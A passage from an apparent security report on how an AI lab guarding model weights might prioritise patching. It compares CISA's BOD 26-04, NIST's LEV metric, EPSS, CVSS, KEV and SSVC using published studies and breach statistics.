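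On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, under which being on the list is only one of four factors. For each flaw on each machine, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) requires an agency to answer four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the machine?
- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

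CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed. The answers determine the deadline for fixing a flaw. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists deadlines from 3 to 60 days, with some flaws left until the machine's next major upgrade. A deadline can change, for instance if the agency takes the machine off the internet.

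The agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. This check, called "forensic triage", begins with preserving evidence that would vanish if the machine lost power. CISA's guidance allows 72 hours from the KEV listing to the final report. For a company guarding model weights, the check may matter more than the short deadline, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

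The directive moved federal policy further from severity scores. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as an instruction to patch by real-world risk instead of CVSS. CISA also decided to stop publishing its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September, according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026).

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that others may mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. It adds that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the timelines, so there is no record yet of how well they can meet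 them.

The directive doesn't bind AI labs, although CISA recommends its approach to any organisation, and a lab that runs systems for a federal agency may have to meet the deadlines under its contract. The directive also exempts national security systems. None of the four questions covers what is on the machine, which would be a problem for a lab that copied the rules unchanged. A server that holds model weights is presumably not open to the internet, so it could get a later deadline than a public web server with nothing valuable on it.

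### NIST's proposal: has someone already exploited it?

EPSS looks 30 days ahead, and the KEV list covers only the past exploitation that CISA knows about and considers relevant. In May 2025 NIST published a proposal by Mell and Spring for estimating the rest. Peter Mell had recently left NIST, and Jonathan Spring, of CISA, was the lead author of the Carnegie Mellon critique *Time to Change the CVSS?*. Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation:

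LEV(*v*, *d*₀, *d*ₙ) ≥ 1 − ∏ (1 − epss(*v*, *d*ᵢ) × weight(*d*ᵢ, *d*ₙ, 30))

Here *v* is the flaw, *d*₀ is the date of its first EPSS score and *d*ₙ is the date of the calculation. The formula divides the time between them into 30-day windows and takes the EPSS score from the first day of each, *d*ᵢ. The weight is 1 for a full window. If the last window is shorter, its weight is its length in days divided by 30. One minus the weighted score is the chance of no exploitation in that window, and ∏ means these chances are multiplied together. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of exploitation in at least one window.

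Mell and Spring's example is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a plug-in for the website software WordPress. Over 20 windows, its EPSS score started at zero, peaked at 0.16 in January 2024 and then stayed around 0.05. Multiplying the chances of no exploitation in each window gives 0.30, so the flaw's LEV is 0.70. A team that looked only at the current score, 0.08, would have had no reason to think the flaw had probably already been exploited.

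The formula has a "≥" because Mell and Spring conclude that LEV is a lower bound. They consider EPSS scores too low for flaws that attackers have used before. Past use shows that an exploit works and is useful to attackers, which makes further use more likely, but the daily scoring leaves out recent sightings.

That conclusion is doubtful because it treats an EPSS score as the probability for a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, whereas FIRST says the score assumes no knowledge of whether the flaw has been exploited. Suppose 100 flaws have the same model inputs, and attackers exploit the same five every month. A calibrated model gives all 100 a score of 5%. After 20 months, each has an LEV of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which is a large overestimate because attackers have still exploited only five. Mell and Spring acknowledge a related danger, that the formula could amplify small errors if its assumption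 of independent windows is wrong.

Their results also vary a lot with the choice of data. For CVEs published since version 3 came out, adding up the LEV values gives an expected 1,006 exploited flaws out of 66,125, or 1.5%. For all CVEs, the figure is 14.6%. Older flaws have had more time to attract attacks, but Mell and Spring warn that the older data contain more errors. One likely source of error is version 1, whose scores covered a year, while the formula treats every score as a 30-day forecast.

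Mell and Spring say that LEV's margin of error is unknown, because testing it would require records of when attackers first exploited each flaw, and no such records are public. NIST asked companies to provide them. Mell and Spring also say that LEV can't replace a KEV list. Even with a cut-off as low as 0.1, LEV picked out no more than 60% of the flaws on CISA's list.

Mell and Spring instead suggest combining LEV with the other two measures by taking the highest of the current EPSS score, the LEV value, and 1 if the flaw is on a KEV list. This stops a low EPSS score from hiding known exploitation, but it mixes a forecast with an estimate about the past, so the result is no longer the probability of an attack in the next 30 days. Several hundred flaws had an LEV close to 1, and many of them were missing from the KEV lists that Mell and Spring checked. The lists could be incomplete, or LEV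 could be too high for these flaws, so Mell and Spring recommend investigating each one before adding it to a list.

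## How well prediction does against severity scores

Researchers judge a ranking rule by its coverage, efficiency and effort. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects for fixing. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit, and effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects. A team that fixes every flaw wastes most of its work, but fixing only the flaws most likely to be exploited leaves many exploited flaws unfixed.

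The 2024 study by Cyentia and FIRST measured this trade-off. Tenable, which sponsored the study, reports in *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* that fixing every flaw with an EPSS score of 0.6 or more gave about 60% coverage at 80% efficiency. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 gave 80% coverage at 50% efficiency. If attackers exploit 1,000 flaws, the higher cut-off requires 750 fixes, 600 of them for exploited flaws. The lower one requires 1,600 fixes, 800 of them for exploited flaws. Only 200 of the extra 850 fixes, fewer than one in four, are for exploited flaws.

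The usual severity rule, "CVSS 7.0 or above", requires far more fixes than EPSS to reach about the same coverage. Jay Jacobs, one of the creators of EPSS, tested the rule on about 239,000 CVEs. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that it had 50.7% effort, 74.6% coverage and about 6% efficiency. For every 1,000 exploited flaws, that means roughly 12,400 fixes to catch 746. Version 4 of EPSS reached about the same coverage with 6% effort and 47% efficiency, or around 1,600 fixes.

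A team that picked half of all flaws at random would catch about half of the exploited ones. Compared with picking the same number of flaws at random, the CVSS rule catches about one and a half times as many exploited flaws, and EPSS catches about twelve times as many.

### The developers' tests

For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues compared a wider set of rules, using the attacks that their partners' sensors detected in December 2022:

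| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or above | 58.1% | 82.1% | about 4% |
| CVSS 9.1 or above | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, top 15% | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS 0.088 or above | 7.3% | 82% | about 45% |
| EPSS 0.36 or above | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Exploit in Metasploit, a toolkit for security testers | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| On the KEV list | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

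The two 15% rows are the closest to a real team's situation, because capacity is usually fixed. For the same number of fixes, ranking by EPSS covered 90% of the exploited flaws and ranking by CVSS covered a third. Every flaw on the KEV list has a history of exploitation, yet the sensors detected no attempts that month on nearly half of them. Attackers may have moved on from those flaws, or the sensors may have missed the attempts.

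The CVSS and EPSS rows are not quite comparable. Efficiency × effort gives the share of all flaws that a rule selected and attackers exploited, and dividing that by coverage gives the share of all flaws that attackers exploited. This share is about 4% in the EPSS rows but 2.7% in the CVSS rows, presumably because the CVSS rows leave out older flaws that never got a version 3 score. If it were 4% in the CVSS rows too, the efficiency of the 7.0 rule would be nearer 6%. The 2025 figures from Jacobs don't have this problem, and they still show about an eightfold difference in effort.

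All these tests use CVSS base scores alone. A member of FIRST's special interest group for EPSS argued in a critique (CERT/CC, 2022) that a team that fills in all the CVSS metrics properly probably does better than one that relies only on EPSS. The EPSS developers' tests can't settle this, because the environmental metrics differ from one machine to the next. So EPSS clearly beats CVSS base scores, which are all that most people use, but it might not beat the full set of metrics that FIRST intends people to use.

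### Version 5

Empirical Security scored versions 4 and 5 on the same data from 4 May 2026. Version 4 got 0.514 and version 5 got 0.633, which the company announced as a 23% improvement. A random guess would get about 0.025 and a perfect model would get 1.

The announcement describes the metric without naming it, but it appears to be the area under the precision-recall curve, which Jacobs and colleagues used for version 3. "Precision" and "recall" are the machine-learning terms for efficiency and coverage. To calculate the area, the tester works down the ranking from the top, records the efficiency at each level of coverage, and averages the results. A random ranking's efficiency equals the share of flaws that attackers exploit, at every level of coverage. The quoted 0.025 fits this, since 2.5% of 318,000 CVEs is about 8,000 flaws, a plausible number for one month.

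On the December 2022 data, version 1 scored 0.30, version 2 scored 0.43, version 3 scored 0.78 and CVSS scored 0.05. Version 4 began counting malware activity and detections on individual computers as exploitation, so the later models had to predict something different, and their scores don't show that the model has got worse since version 3. Scores on this metric also tend to be lower when exploited flaws are rarer.

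The people reporting these results have a commercial interest in them. Jacobs ends the version 4 announcement by offering paid support, with hourly updates, from Empirical Security, which also sells its own model. Empirical Security says that nine in ten of the flaws in that model's top 2% later showed exploitation activity, compared with one in ten of those with a CVSS score of 10. Tenable includes EPSS in its scanning software. The gap between prediction and CVSS is large enough that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. But the version 5 result comes from a single date, and the announcement doesn't say whether the developers chose the final model before seeing its results.

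### A test against later KEV listings

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared CVSS and EPSS without relying on the developers' sensors. They analysed CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 separately from those published in the first three months of 2026. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication and removed any flaw already on the KEV list. They then selected the top 5% by CVSS and the top 5% by EPSS, and counted how many flaws in each group CISA added to the list over the next 180 days. EPSS was at version 4 throughout.

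| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each method selected | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later joined the KEV list | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 (possible range 3 to 9) | 4 (possible range 1 to 5) |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

The ranges come from ties in the CVSS scores. In both periods, the cut-off fell among flaws that all scored 9.8, and there were far more of them than places left. In 2025, CVSS scores alone determined only 241 of the 1,919 places, and the tie-breaking rule (oldest first) filled the other 1,678. Even with the best possible choice among the tied flaws, CVSS would have caught nine of the 40, well short of 16. In early 2026, which method did better depended on how the ties were broken.

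Random selection would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in 2025, so EPSS did eight times as well as chance and CVSS two and a half times. This supports the developers' finding that EPSS outperforms CVSS, though its lead was smaller than in their own tests. The early 2026 result adds little either way, because eleven flaws are too few to tell whether EPSS got worse or had bad luck.

A lab that fixed every flaw in either top 5% selection would have worked through about 3,600 flaws from 2025 and still missed 21 of the 40 that were later added to the list. Doubling the EPSS selection to the top 10% raised the number of these flaws it included only from 16 to 20.

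The CVSS result also depended on who supplied the scores. NVD supplied only about a fifth of them in 2025 and a third in early 2026. When Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded the scores from other providers, ranking by CVSS caught one flaw in the first period and none in the second. A team that ranks by severity and accepts only NVD's scores will do even worse than the main comparison suggests, and NIST's decision to score fewer flaws makes this problem more pressing.

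### Low scores for exploited flaws

The most critical study of EPSS is *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, by Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues. It compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and an academic measure called the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was close to zero for every pair of systems.

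Part of this disagreement comes from how it was measured. Koscinski and colleagues calculated kappa for CVSS and EPSS by dividing both scales into ten equal bands and checking whether each flaw fell into the same band on both. But exploitation is rare, so a well-calibrated forecast gives nearly every flaw a probability below 0.1, while most CVSS scores are in the upper half of the scale. The two scores would rarely fall into the same band even if they ranked all the flaws identically. When the researchers compared rankings instead, they found a weak to moderate correlation between CVSS and EPSS. Some disagreement is also expected because the two systems measure different things.

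Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a proprietary score from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which employs three of the researchers. They found a similar lack of agreement between the systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that attackers hit in 2015. Like the Microsoft study, this shows that the choice of system matters, but a team can't tell from disagreement alone which system to trust.

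The results on actual exploitation are stronger evidence against EPSS. Thirteen of the 600 Microsoft flaws were on the KEV list. CVSS scored 12 of them at 7.0 or higher, but it also scored over half of all 600 that high. EPSS gave nine of the 13 a score below 0.1, had no score yet for three, and gave only one a high score. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) points out that 13 is a small number of cases.

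Koscinski and colleagues then looked at all 1,226 flaws on the KEV list at the time, using EPSS scores from the start of each month before CISA listed them. Only 19.9% had ever reached 0.5, and 8.3% had reached 0.9. Another 22.4% had no score before listing. Of the flaws with a score, about 26% had reached 0.5.

These figures need adjusting for the age of the data and for the cut-off. The KEV list already held 922 flaws at the end of April 2023, less than two months after version 3 came out, so for about three-quarters of the 1,226 flaws the study mostly measured versions 1 and 2, which were much weaker. The cut-off, a probability of 0.5, is very demanding. Version 3 put only 7.3% of all flaws above 0.088, and a flaw at 0.2 would already be near the front of any sensible queue. Koscinski and colleagues showed that EPSS seldom gives exploited flaws a high probability in advance, but they didn't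 test whether it ranks those flaws above the rest.

Lowering the EPSS cut-off only partly solves the problem of missed vulnerabilities. The security blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025) calculated that a cut-off of 10% misses half of the KEV list, while a cut-off of 0.1% selects nearly a quarter of the year's CVEs.

### Combining the three

If KEV, EPSS and CVSS each miss something, a combination might do better. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) proposes fixing a flaw urgently if its CVSS score is at least 7.0 and it is either on the KEV list or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. The paper tests this rule on 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security companies' public reports identified 90 of these as exploited.

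| Rule | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or above | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| EPSS 0.088 or above | 48.9% | 4.9% |
| KEV list | 86.7% | 74.3% |
| Combined rule | 85.6% | 9.1% |

Shimizu and Hashimoto emphasise that the combined rule is 18 times as efficient as CVSS and cuts the urgent workload by about 95%, from 16,182 flaws to around 850. Both claims are correct, but the KEV list alone did better on both measures. It selected about 105 flaws and caught 78 of the 90, while the combined rule selected about 850 and caught 77.

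The KEV list and EPSS together caught 85 flaws: 37 that both selected, 41 that only KEV selected and seven that only EPSS selected. Adding EPSS to the KEV list therefore caught seven more flaws but required several hundred more fixes. The CVSS condition then removed eight exploited flaws, including two that Shimizu and Hashimoto thought it should have kept. The 48 flaws that they say neither method would catch individually are the 41 plus the seven, so one of the two methods did catch each of them.

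However, this wasn't really a test of prediction. The KEV list and the EPSS scores both date from 30 April 2023, the last day of the study period, when much of the exploitation had presumably already happened. CISA had probably seen many of the same reports, which would give its list a big advantage, while the EPSS scores were forecasts of attacks in May. The result does support a simpler policy of fixing whatever is on the KEV list, using EPSS to look for flaws that aren't on it yet, and not dropping a flaw that attackers are known to use just because its CVSS score is middling.

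### Does the score rise too late?

A common complaint is that EPSS reacts to exploitation instead of predicting it. In *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, Nucleus Security, which sells vulnerability-management software, tracked 22 flaws before and after CISA added them to the KEV list. It found that the median change in score was 121 times larger after listing than before, and that all 22 scores rose on the second day after listing. A similar study by Rianna Parla at Purdue University, in ReversingLabs' *EPSS Is Not Foolproof*, had more mixed results, with EPSS giving advance warning of some KEV listings but not of many others.

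A jump in score after listing is expected, since version 3 used the KEV list as an input and later versions may do the same. How useful the earlier score was depends on how highly it ranked the flaw before listing, not on the size of the jump. For example, a flaw that goes from 0.1 to 0.7 on listing looks "late" if judged by the jump, even though 0.1 might already have put it in the top tenth of all flaws.

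Martinuz and Ceravolo studied 40 flaws from 2025 and found that 16 were in EPSS's top 5% before CISA added them to its KEV list. One flaw, CVE-2025-68613, had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 by day 30, more than seven weeks before CISA listed it. Its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 when NVD's rating became available, which removed it from the CVSS selection. Attackers may have been using the flaw well before CISA listed it, so the EPSS score could still have risen after the first attack, but it rose before the public warning that most teams have to rely on.

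Still, the complaint is right about the fastest cases. Of the 2025 flaws that CISA added to its KEV list within 210 days of publication, about 70 were added in the first week, 22 in the rest of the first month and 40 later. So more than half were on the list before a weekly patching meeting could have discussed their scores. Of the 22, EPSS scores from day seven and CVSS scores each caught ten. EPSS did better than CVSS in the slower group, where exploit code and discussion had time to accumulate. For the fast group, a lab has to rely on watching for new KEV entries and patching quickly, or on hardening that makes the flaw less useful to attackers.

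runZero, another security company, argues that sudden rises are themselves a useful early warning if a team watches for them every day. That is plausible for flaws not yet on the KEV list. For the rises that Nucleus Security recorded, a team would learn sooner by reading the list.

### What counts as exploited

EPSS's developers train and test it on private data. In 2022, when version 2 was current, CERT/CC estimated that only about 10% of CVEs had a signature that would let the sensors recognise an attack. If attackers use a flaw that has no signature, it counts as unexploited in both the training and test data, so the model can be wrong about the flaw and still be scored as correct. CERT/CC also guessed that the sensors were mostly on ordinary office networks, and advised organisations with other kinds of network to check that EPSS works for them before relying on it.

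The developers have since added more sources, including the malware and endpoint data in version 4, which should reduce this problem, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Jacobs says in Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* that KEV flaws with low EPSS scores are more likely to require local access, as Copy Fail does. Local flaws are a particular concern for a lab because an intruder who already has a foothold needs them to reach the weights.

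EPSS can be checked against the KEV list without the private data, but the list is incomplete. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* counted 1,513 flaws on it, against 4,599 on a similar list from the company VulnCheck, which includes all of CISA's. A test that treats the KEV list as the truth will therefore mark some correct predictions as false alarms. The test can also be circular, because a model that uses the list as an input will score listed flaws highly. In *KEVGraph* (2026), a study of flaws in JavaScript packages, fixing flaws in EPSS order reached a KEV flaw on the first fix, while CVSS order reached one on the 18th. But the study included only five KEV flaws, and it appears to have used scores from after CISA had listed them. Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided the circularity by removing every flaw that was already on the list when they took the scores.

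The results depend heavily on what a study counts as exploitation. jericho.blog's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities KEV Thoughts Part Two* (2024) collected published estimates of the share of flaws that attackers exploit, including 0.9% from the security company Qualys for part of 2024 and 6.4% from the EPSS developers for 2016 to 2022. The KEV list had 5.9% coverage when Jacobs and colleagues counted every attempt that a sensor detected, and 86.7% when Shimizu and Hashimoto counted only flaws in security companies' reports. EPSS version 4 had 47% efficiency in its developers' test and 0.83% in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, which counted only new KEV listings.

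Detected attempts and KEV listings are both reasonable measures of exploitation, but efficiency figures should be quoted with the definition they use, and a lab can't assume that either definition matches the attacks it most needs to stop. The comparison between methods is more robust than the figures. EPSS needed far fewer fixes than the "7.0 or above" rule in the developers' tests. It was also more efficient in Shimizu and Hashimoto's tests, although there it caught only about half as many exploited flaws as the rule did.

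### Scores that keep changing

Teams also complain that EPSS scores change too much to plan around. Hellsten and colleagues cite an analysis by Tan and colleagues, who followed the scores for 360 days and found that an average of 677 changed each day, or about one in 400 of the roughly 270,000 flaws in the data. Rises were more than three times as common as falls.

Changes in the scores matter less if the top of the list stays the same. Martinuz and Ceravolo compared each method's top 5% at seven days and 30 days after publication. In 2025, 13.5% of the EPSS selection changed, compared with 24.6% of the CVSS selection. In early 2026 the figures were 15.4% and 20.1%. CVSS base scores are supposed to be fixed, but new ratings arrive during the first month, and so many flaws have tied scores that a small change can move one into or out of the top 5%. EPSS did show larger movements further down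 the ranking, where they rarely affect what a team fixes this week.

New versions of the model are more disruptive. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post comparing versions 3 and 4, explains that the same cut-off selected a different share of flaws in version 4 because the developers had changed what counted as exploitation. The switch to version 5 also shifted the scores of individual flaws. According to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, that flaw's score stayed between 0.04% and 0.05% from April 2026 until 15 June, the day version 5 began, when it rose to 0.71%. The flaw was still very unlikely to be exploited, but a rule that flags any tenfold increase would have raised an alarm.

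A fixed cut-off such as 0.088, which comes from the version 3 test, therefore has no particular justification under version 5. If a team instead fixes as many of the top-ranked flaws as it has time for, its workload will stay steady when the model changes, though some flaws will probably move up or down the queue overnight.

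## What a global score does not know about a lab's own systems

EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world, so Copy Fail's score was the same for a student's laptop as for a server that stores model weights. A lab needs to know the chance that an attacker will exploit the flaw on one of the lab's own machines and get closer to the weights by doing so.

In *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*, Empirical Security, which makes EPSS, endorses Anthropic's advice to patch everything on the KEV list and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold. The company calls this only a first step, because EPSS describes attackers across the internet and lacks information about an organization's own environment. The missing information includes what is running, what an attacker can reach, which machines matter most, which controls are already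 in place and where a fix would be risky.

### From "exploited somewhere" to "exploited here"

Suppose a scanner finds the same flawed library on two hundred of a lab's machines. On many of them, no program may ever load the library, so an attacker has nothing to exploit. On others, the library runs only inside a service that no outsider can connect to. *JAF* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted triage of cloud vulnerabilities, argues that these conditions aren't easy to check, because a program's role and its open ports are "seemingly basic" facts that take careful inference in practice.

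An attacker's gain from a flaw depends mostly on the permissions of the account running the flawed program. If that account can read the weights, one exploit may be enough. If it can read only its own logs, the attacker needs another flaw or a stolen password to get further. A machine that never holds weights can still be critical, for example if it installs software on the machines that do. Controls further along the attacker's route also matter. For example, a strict limit on outgoing bandwidth, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, makes every flaw behind it less useful to a thief.

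Finally, a global score doesn't show what a fix would break. For example, an update might be incompatible with the lab's training software. CERT/CC wrote in its 2022 critique of EPSS that it knew of no good public system for estimating the cost of a fix.

Empirical Security sells a product to fill this gap. It trains its "Local Models" on data about a customer's machines, controls, monitoring and repair history to predict what attackers are likely to exploit there. The post gives no test results for these models. It also claims that no other company is focused on the problem. That is hard to reconcile with *Prioritizing patching*, where Wixey wrote for Sophos around December 2024 that several paid services may combine scores with information about the customer's systems. Outsiders can't evaluate those services either.

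### The SSVC decision tree

The main public method for adding local facts is free. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed SSVC as a set of decision trees and invited others to test them. Software makers and the organisations that install their products use different trees. A lab patching its own servers would use the one for "deployers", which CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* sets out in its current form:

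| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attackers are using the flaw | None; Public PoC (exploit code is public, or the method is well known); Active |
| System Exposure | How easily an attacker can get at the system | Small (a local program or a highly controlled network); Controlled; Open |
| Automatable | Whether attackers can reliably automate every step up to and including exploitation | No; Yes |
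| Human Impact | How badly an attack would harm people's safety or the organisation's mission | Low; Medium; High; Very high |

The answers lead to one of four priorities. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means putting everyone on the fix, even if normal operations have to stop.

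The analyst assesses one fix on one installed version of a product, so the same patch can be urgent on a public server and routine on an internal one. This requires an inventory of what the organisation runs and where. An effective temporary measure, such as a firewall rule, might change a system's exposure from Open to Controlled and lower the priority of the patch, but only until someone changes the rule.

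### An insulin pump, step by step

CERT/CC's *Worked Example* applies version 1 of the deployer tree to CVE-2018-14781, a flaw in Medtronic insulin pumps. An attacker could record a pump's radio signals and replay them to make the pump deliver an unwanted dose. The deployer in the example is a fictional hospital that gives the pumps to patients.

1. **Exploitation:** The analyst finds no published exploit and no reported attacks. Replaying a signal is a standard technique, however, so the answer is Public PoC.
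2. **Exposure:** An attacker nearly always has to be physically close to the pump. The analyst chooses Small, after some hesitation over a phone app that can also connect to it.
3. **Mission impact:** Version 1 treats mission and safety separately. An essential function of the hospital would fail, because its devices could harm patients, but emergency care, surgery and most other functions would continue. The analyst chooses the second most severe answer.
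4. **Safety impact:** A severe error in dosing can kill within hours. The analyst assumes that the hospital monitors patients well enough to prevent deaths, and again chooses the second most severe answer.

The pump flaw is therefore rated "out-of-cycle". Its CVSS score was 5.3, so a team following the "7.0 or above" rule would have left it alone. In the pilot study that supplied this example, a flaw in the finance program Sage XRT Treasury scored 8.8 but was rated "scheduled", because there was no sign of exploitation and less risk to safety.

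The current table gives a different result for the pump. Once the analyst has chosen Public PoC and Small, the result can't be higher than scheduled, whatever the other two answers are.

### The tree on a weights server

This cap matters for a lab because a server holding model weights presumably sits on a highly controlled network and counts as Small. Of the 72 combinations in the table, only three lead to "immediate", and all three require an Open system under active attack. A Small system can reach out-of-cycle at most, and only with reliable evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. Between Copy Fail's disclosure and CISA's confirmation of attacks, the table would have put a weights server's fix in the regular maintenance queue, even with Human Impact rated Very high.

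For most organisations that is reasonable, because isolation makes an attack harder. But a lab that fears a thief with an unreported exploit may never see the evidence that would raise the priority. Such a lab can change the table. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to adapt the process but advises them not to change the definitions of the decision points.

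Those definitions fit theft awkwardly. Mission impact covers functions that stop working, and a lab can still run its model after someone copies the weights. The lab would have to treat losing sole control of the weights as a mission failure, or count harm from misuse of the model under safety. Wixey's description of the tree includes another question, "value density", about the resources an attacker would gain. That question would suit a weights server well, but it isn't in the current table. The table also has no question about what the fix would break.

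### Do analysts agree?

The evidence on agreement comes from one small pilot, which CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* reports. Six analysts, five of whom had designed the method, each assessed nine flaws. All six worked from the same fact sheets, so they could disagree only about how to interpret the facts. CERT/CC measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is read like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters:

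| Decision | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.807 |
| Exposure | 0.480 |
| Mission impact | 0.146 |
| Safety impact | 0.122 |
| Final priority for a deployer | 0.295 |

Analysts agreed closely on exploitation, which anyone can look up, but poorly on mission and safety, which depend on the organisation. Mission and safety had five possible answers each, which may explain part of the difference. But the final priorities also varied, and on at least one flaw two analysts were two steps apart on the four-step scale. CERT/CC's own pages also differ on the insulin pump's exposure. The most common answer in the pilot was Controlled, but the answer in the worked example is Small.

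The designers made about ten changes after the pilot, including clearer definitions, but did not repeat the agreement test. The new wording may have improved agreement. However, five of the six analysts already knew the intended meanings, so outsiders might agree even less.

### Does it produce a useful ranking?

In late 2024, Wixey knew of no independent research on SSVC's effectiveness. Later studies have compared SSVC's output with other scores, using decision trees like CISA's. CISA's tree replaces exposure with technical impact and sorts flaws into Track, Track\*, Attend and Act, from least to most urgent. CISA publishes answers to three of the tree's four questions but leaves the fourth, on mission and well-being, to each organisation.

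That last answer can outweigh the others. When *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* set it to medium for all 600 Microsoft flaws, the top three categories held 8, 13 and 37 of them. When it was set to high, those categories held more than half. A lab that treats every machine as vital will therefore get little help in choosing which flaws to fix first. On the reconstructed Ukrainian power network, Hellsten and colleagues found that 621 of 659 records were rated Track, the lowest category. The tree doesn't rank records within a category, so a team would need another way to order those 621.

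One option is to combine the tree with other scores. Hellsten and colleagues propose this formula:

Priority = CVSS × (SSVC ÷ 10) × (1 + EPSS)

Track counts as 2, Track\* as 5, Attend as 8 and Act as 10. Moving a flaw from Track to Act multiplies its priority by five, while raising its EPSS score from 0 to 1 only doubles it. The ranking therefore depends heavily on four numbers the researchers chose, and they say nobody has validated the formula. In its critique, CERT/CC suggests a simpler link, in which a high EPSS score can help set the answer for exploitation if an organisation's network resembles the ones that supply EPSS data.

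Language models could do some of this work. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked four models to answer CISA's questions for 384 flaws, and invented a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre to supply the missing mission values. All four models tended to overstate the risk, and three gave more false alarms than correct recommendations. The models included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than current ones, so the results are poor evidence of what a lab could do now. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review from November, still found fewer studies of prioritisation than of severity scoring, and the prioritisation results were more heavily qualified.

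There appears to be no public evaluation of SSVC, or of any other scheme for ranking fixes, at a frontier lab.

### Weaknesses without a CVE

Many of a lab's weaknesses will never have a CVE, because the catalogue is for flaws in products that other people use. It normally leaves out bugs in a lab's private training code, storage mistakenly left open to the whole company, accounts with more permissions than their owners need, and passwords left in shared files. None of these can get an EPSS score or be added to the KEV list. In its critique of EPSS, CERT/CC advises against using it for teams whose work is largely misconfigurations and other problems without CVEs.

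SSVC can rate a weakness that has no CVE, which Wixey counts among its advantages. Nobody will publish an exploit for one lab's badly configured storage, but SSVC's "Public PoC" rating also covers any weakness with a well-known method of exploitation, which surely includes logging in with a leaked password. An analyst still has to find the leaked password first, whereas a scanner can match installed software against the CVE catalogue automatically.

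### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much a CVE-only queue misses. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Among the 19,905 that didn't result from an error or from misuse of legitimate access, attackers first got in as follows:

| First way in | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% |
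| Phishing | 16% |
| Abusing credentials, such as stolen passwords | 13% |
| Pretexting (tricking someone with an invented story) | 6% |

For the first time in the report's 19-year history, exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way for a breach to begin, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). This is a good argument for patching, but the other three starting points in the table add up to 35% of breaches if no breach is counted twice, and a patch would not have stopped most of those. The table also omits breaches that began with a mistake or an insider. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), miscellaneous errors account for 8% of breaches and privilege misuse for 3%.

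Credentials matter more once an attacker is inside. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, published by CIS, a non-profit that writes security guidelines, reports that 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage, three times the share that started with it. CIS blames poor authentication and excessive privileges. An intruder in a lab's office network would probably need several more steps to reach the weights, and with a compromised account that has broad permissions, they could take any of those steps without an exploit.

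Organisations are also slow to fix these problems. Verizon looked at cloud accounts belonging to outside suppliers and found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and permission misconfigurations. The median for flaws on the KEV list is 43 days, though the two figures come from different groups of organisations. One likely reason for the gap is that nobody publishes a daily score or a federal deadline for an account with too many permissions.

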